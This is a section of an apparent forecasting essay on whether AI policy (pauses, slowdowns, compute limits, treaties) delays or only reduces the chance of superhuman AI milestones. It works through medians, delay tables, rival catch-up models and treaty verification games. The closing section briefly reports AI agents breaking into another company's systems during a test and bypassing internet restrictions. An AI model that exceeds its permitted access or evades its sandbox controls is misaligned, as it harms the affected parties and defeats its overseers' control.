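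## Whether policy changes the date or only the probability

The AI Futures Project's forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. The group's August forecasts made a similar assumption, which Lifland and colleagues worded as going as fast as is technically feasible. Because such forecasts leave out policy, they cannot show whether a law, a treaty or a pause would change the date.

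A policy might delay the crossing, or it might prevent the crossing in some futures and leave the date unchanged in the rest. These effects are easy to confuse because a lower chance of crossing also changes one of the medians that forecasters report.

### Conditional and unconditional medians

The conditional median is the median crossing date among only those futures in which the measure crosses the threshold. The unconditional median is the date by which the chance of crossing reaches 50%, counting futures in which it never happens. Write *p* for the chance that the crossing ever happens. Then

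chance of crossing by a date = p × share of eventual crossings that come by that date

The unconditional median is the date by which a share 0.5/*p* of eventual crossings have happened, where *p* is the probability of ever crossing. If *p* is 0.8, that share is 62.5%, so the unconditional median is the 62.5th percentile of the conditional distribution. If *p* is below 0.5, the share would have to exceed 100%, so there is no unconditional median.

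Suppose that a ban prevents the crossing in some futures, regardless of how fast AI is progressing in them, and has no effect in the others. With a 30% spread in the growth rate, the common example gives these unconditional medians in months:

| Chance of ever crossing | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 13.5 | 55.7 |
| 80% | 14.9 | 61.3 |
| 60% | 18.1 | 74.5 |
| 55% | 20.2 | 83.2 |
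| 40% | none | none |

The conditional medians are 13.5 and 55.7 months in every row. A ban with a 40% chance of working therefore moves the unconditional far median by 19 months, even though it slows nobody down when it fails.

Real bans would be more likely to stop slow futures than fast ones, because slow progress gives governments more time to act. Suppose a permanent ban takes effect after 48 months and always works. By then 31% of futures have crossed the far threshold, and the rest never will. The conditional median, which counts only futures that cross, falls from 55.7 months to 41, although progress has not sped up in any future. Someone who saw only the conditional medians might conclude that the ban had made the crossing happen sooner.

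In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The median probability was 80%. If it did happen, the median expert gave 2050 as the year, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

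The 62.5th percentile is halfway between the 50th (2050) and the 75th (2065), so linear interpolation puts the unconditional median near 2057. If a treaty cut the chance from 80% to two thirds without changing the conditional dates, the unconditional median would move to 2065.

This calculation combines the panel's middle probability, 80%, with its middle date, 2050, as if one person had given both answers, but perhaps no panelist did. For example, three panelists might answer 99% and 2035, 80% and 2050, and 40% and 2070. The first two would have unconditional medians of about 2035 and 2057, and the third would have none. If the first and third panelists swapped dates, the panel would still report 80% and 2050, but the middle of the three unconditional medians would move from about 2057 to about 2070. To get a proper unconditional median, the institute would have to calculate one for each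 panelist before pooling them.

The effect of policy also depends on how the question defines AGI. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it is commercially available and costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. A law against selling such a system could delay this milestone for years without slowing the technology.

A forecaster whose date assumes no slowdown can account for policy by giving a slowdown a probability. With a 40% chance of a two-year stop before the far crossing, and the same 30% spread in the growth rate as before, the median moves later by about ten months. A certain stop would move it by the full 24 months.

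### How much delay each policy causes

A complete stop delays the crossing by its own length, wherever the threshold is, provided that it starts before the crossing and growth then resumes at its old pace. A lasting slowdown acts only on the time that remains when it begins. If a policy multiplies the growth rate by *g*, then

delay = (original crossing time − start of the policy) × (1/g − 1)

The table gives delays in months for the common example.

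| Policy | Near threshold | Far threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month stop | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Growth halved at once | 13.5 | 55.7 |
| Growth halved after 6 months | 7.5 | 49.7 |
| Growth halved after 12 months | 1.5 | 43.7 |
| Growth halved after 14 months | 0 | 41.7 |

Waiting a year before halving growth loses almost nine tenths of the delay at the near threshold, but only about a fifth at the far one. The late policy still delays the far crossing by more than three and a half years, while it delays the near crossing by only six or seven weeks. An analyst who tests it on the near threshold alone may therefore wrongly conclude that policy cannot affect timing.

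Uncertainty about the growth rate makes waiting riskier than it appears from the median alone. With a 30% spread, about a third of futures cross the near threshold within 12 months, and a policy that begins in month 12 does nothing in those futures.

The policy has less time to work when progress is accelerating. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the earlier example, halving the speed of progress after a year leaves the near date unchanged and delays the far one by 18.8 months.

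Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, with the stated aim of gaining an extra year or two. How hard gaining that time would be depends on the threshold and the starting date. The table shows how much a lasting policy would have to cut the growth rate to delay the crossing by one year.

| Start of the policy | Near threshold | Far threshold |
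|---|---|---|
| At once | 47% | 18% |
| After 12 months | 89% | 22% |

For a two-year delay from an immediate start, the cuts are 64% and 30%. Gaining an extra year is a modest goal when the threshold is distant, but requires close to a complete halt when it is only weeks away.

### Slower growth in computing power

Governments could also slow AI indirectly, by limiting the chips, electricity or money that go into it. The slowdown in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* comes from one company's budget, but the same calculation would apply to a policy that restrains computing power. It rests on three steps:

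1. An AI system's time horizon depends on the effective compute used to train it.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use computing power, and the improvements may get harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is then proportional to the growth rate of computing power for experiments.
3. Both the horizon and computing power grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, this can happen only if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces the same percentage increase in the horizon.

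Together these give

future horizon growth = past horizon growth / past compute growth × future compute growth

As a test, the paper compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, because models in a family share algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude. The line levelled off somewhat at the top, and the paper does not call the evidence decisive.

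OpenAI's spending forecasts end in 2030. For later years, the paper assumes that the company's computing power keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate and that the amount of computation a dollar buys keeps growing at its historical rate.

Growth in computing power slows from about 2028 on this path, and the delays range from two years for a one-week horizon to seven years for a one-month horizon at 80% success. Nearer milestones are delayed less because a larger share of the wait for them falls in the fast-growth years. The common example shows the same effect if growth halves after 24 months and the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon.

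| Task length | Success rate | Original crossing (months) | Delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | 13.5 | 0 |
| One month | 80% | 22.8 | 0 |
| One year | 50% | 27.9 | 3.9 |
| One year | 80% | 37.2 | 13.2 |
| 125 years | 50% | 55.7 | 31.7 |
| 125 years | 80% | 65.0 | 41.0 |

Raising the required success rate on one-year tasks from 50% to 80% more than triples the delay, because most of the remaining wait then falls in the slow period.

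The model also suggests that freezing the size of training runs while experiments kept growing would cut horizon growth by only about half. This is because, in the paper's rough figures, a given percentage rise in computing power for experiments adds about 0.95 times as much to effective compute as the same rise in training compute.

All these delays would be shorter if AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without more chips, a possibility that the model excludes.

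### The case that policy cannot change the date

Someone who accepts this arithmetic can still doubt that any real policy would slow the leading edge of AI. The doubt rests on four premises: rivals will carry on, progress will catch up after a pause, the threshold is too close, and enforcement will fail. Each is partly true, and a forecaster can estimate how much each reduces the delay.

#### Rivals carry on

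If the United States stopped and China did not, the first crossing anywhere in the world would depend on China. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) puts the American lead at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up with a halted United States, because much of China's progress comes from American algorithms and from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and a halt would leave less to copy. The group concludes that domestic policy alone can gain a year or so at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

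A model by the economist Li Gan makes this mechanism explicit. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides the follower's progress into its own research and the spread of ideas from the leader:

follower's progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the capability gap that the spread of ideas closes each month. Because that contribution shrinks with the gap, the last stretch of catching up is slow. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, and *u* is the ratio of borrowed to home-grown progress when the leader stops, then

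catch-up time / original lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, *u* is about 3.9, so borrowing accounts for 80% of the follower's progress. Both inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. The share would be 94% with a lag of four months and 58% with a lag of eight.

The follower also slows down once it has caught up and has nobody left to copy. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. If the leader halted permanently at the start, the equations imply that the follower would finish the takeoff alone after about 48 months, two and a half years later than the leader would have.

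A government that feared losing its lead would not wait that long. If the leader restarted as soon as the follower caught up, after 12 months, the takeoff would end about five months later than without a pause. Rivals who carry on can therefore remove most, but not all, of the delay from a unilateral pause.

Policy can also change the rivalry itself. Burtsev compares three illustrative research environments:

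| Environment | Research effort | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The global competition environment reaches AGI first, but the open ecosystem reaches ASI first despite a third less effort, because each group's improvements make the others more productive. The environments differ in several inputs, and Burtsev chose all the input values for illustration. Still, the results suggest that rules on sharing models and methods could affect when a distant threshold such as ASI is reached as much as rules on spending could.

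#### Progress catches up after a pause

The six-month stop in the common example causes a six-month delay because growth then resumes at its old pace. But growth may be faster after a pause if chips accumulate and researchers keep having ideas during it. Suppose growth runs at twice its old pace after the stop until the horizon is back on its previous trend. A stop that begins immediately then has no effect on the near crossing, because the horizon returns to the trend in month 12. A stop that begins in month 10 still delays the near crossing by 4.2 months, because the horizon reaches the threshold before it returns to the trend.

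Gan's model allows a more careful estimate. Computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone may use it for research, and research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A leader that pauses at the start of the takeoff therefore restarts with more chips and moves faster. The model implies these times in months:

| Length of pause | Takeoff after the restart | Delay to the end of takeoff |
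|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

Catching up recovers more than half of the time lost to a one-year pause, but only two fifths of the time lost to a three-year pause. Even with unlimited chips, the leader could regain at most 18 months, the time the takeoff would have taken without a pause. These estimates of the time regained may be too high, because Gan assumes that companies keep buying chips at the same rate during the pause. Investors might buy fewer if nobody could use them to train better models.

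The fast restart is itself a problem, because a three-year pause squeezes the whole takeoff into less than four months. Society gains time before the takeoff but has much less time during it. The AI Futures Project compares the unused chips to dry tinder and proposes a mechanism for international agreements that it calls mutually assured compute destruction. Limiting the growth of computing power during the pause would address the same problem earlier.

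#### The threshold is too close

The delay table showed that halving growth one year from now hardly moves the near crossing. This is a sound objection to a gradual slowdown that starts late. It is much weaker against a complete stop, which delays the crossing by the stop's full length even if it begins only a week before, and it hardly applies to thresholds further away.

The objection matters for a popular strategy. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) recommend that governments avoid overregulating in the short term and build the capacity to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. If the later regulation halves the growth rate, each month of waiting shortens the delay it achieves by a month. If governments instead build the capacity to stop training at short notice, waiting does not shorten the delay as long as they act before the crossing. The strategy therefore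 depends on having a fast and strong measure ready and recognising when to use it.

A trigger can come very late. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revise their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. In the common example, the horizon reaches two working weeks, or 80 hours, after 9.3 months. Halving growth at that point delays the near crossing by 4.2 months and the far crossing by 46 months.

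The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require a pause today with little setup time, although preparation would make it more effective and less costly. Its members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time an Automated Coder exists, which at the time of writing they expected to happen between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether it should begin now. They think starting earlier adds more time before an Automated Coder and less time to the takeoff afterwards, so the right time to start depends on which period is more dangerous.

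#### Enforcement fails

Some policies are much easier to check than others. The AI Futures Project proposes four measures for the United States:

- **A temporary pause:** for example, companies must use all their computing power to serve customers.
- **Minimum shares:** for example, at least 70% of computing power goes to customers and 25% to safety research, with most of the results and code published.
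- **An age limit:** only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
- **A risk limit:** for example, no more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

An auditor can check computing shares against records. For the age limit, someone has to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the risk limit relies on judgement throughout.

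The minimum shares leave 5% of computing power for research on more capable models. The group assumes that safety work accidentally contributes the equivalent of another 5%, for an effective 10%. Gan's leader spends 50% at full speed, and under his square-root rule a cut from 50% to 10% leaves 45% of the original pace. Applied to the common example from the first day, this slowdown adds 17 months to the near crossing and 69 months to the far one. The age limit is harder to convert into a delay because it mainly weakens the feedback from AI to AI research, so it has little effect if that feedback is small.

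The AI Futures Project prefers the risk limit in principle, since it slows companies mainly in the late, dangerous part of takeoff, when time is most valuable. In Gan's model, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the probability of catastrophe on the leader's own frontier from 75% to 65%, but with a rival racing, it raises the global probability from 80% to 97%, because the rival catches up when both systems are most capable. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, but they show why a delay that is useful in one country can be harmful without an agreement.

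The AI Futures Project's Plan A aims for such an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that under the plan, a verified slowdown by the United States and China would spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. In Gan's summary, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

Gan asks how long a pause like this could hold if either side might cheat. Both countries freeze their capability, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so a secret programme would need less and less time to reach the frozen frontier. The argument then has four steps:

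1. The follower's catch-up time is the leader's window for discovering a secret programme and restarting its own.
2. If inspections produce *m* findings per month on average, the chance of catching a cheat within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−mw).
3. Each country values cooperation at 2.5, undetected cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. Honesty pays if *m* is at least 0.383/w, where 0.383 is ln(2.2/1.5).
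4. Monitoring costs each country 27m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, so neither will pay for more than 0.056 findings per month.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no |

The required monitoring reaches the limit after 18.9 months, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. The capability gap is still the same as on the first day, so a country that watched only the gap would miss the change.

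The figure of 18.9 months is not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. Gan assumed the payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the leader's 12-month window, and says that no evidence guides the values that countries place on survival and control. The date responds strongly to these inputs:

| Change | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
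| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

The payoffs also understate the danger in Gan's own scenario. With the catastrophe risks the scenario implies, a race at the start of the pause would be so deadly that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond would not be credible. Cooperation could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the calibration, a follower that cheats for the full three years overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes the takeoff first.

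The direction of the result is more certain than the date, because any agreement that lets chips accumulate shortens the warning time. Negotiators could respond with inspections that tighten over time or with an earlier restart. Preparing verification measures would also help, and an August 2026 report from IFP, a US policy institute, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to do so. The report follows a call by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research.

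Even an agreement that collapses delays the takeoff, unless enforcement fails almost at once. If both countries kept to the pause for 18.9 months and then raced at full speed, Gan's equations imply that the leader would finish the takeoff about nine months later than without a pause.

### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI describes pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic describes halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

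In September, after another agent got round its internet restrictions, OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

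The August pauses were small compared with the other changes considered in this section, covering only part of the work at two companies. Even if all progress everywhere had stopped for two weeks, both crossings in the common example would come two weeks later, and the horizon would be 8% lower than otherwise. No current measurement could detect that difference, since METR's interval for a single model spans a factor of more than six.

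Figures from the autumn show no general slowdown. METR's study of Anthropic still found the company progressing about twice as fast as before, though the estimate is rough and could easily miss the loss of a few weeks. In November, thezvi still described joint action by companies or governments to limit the pace as possible, and expected timelines to lengthen if it happened.
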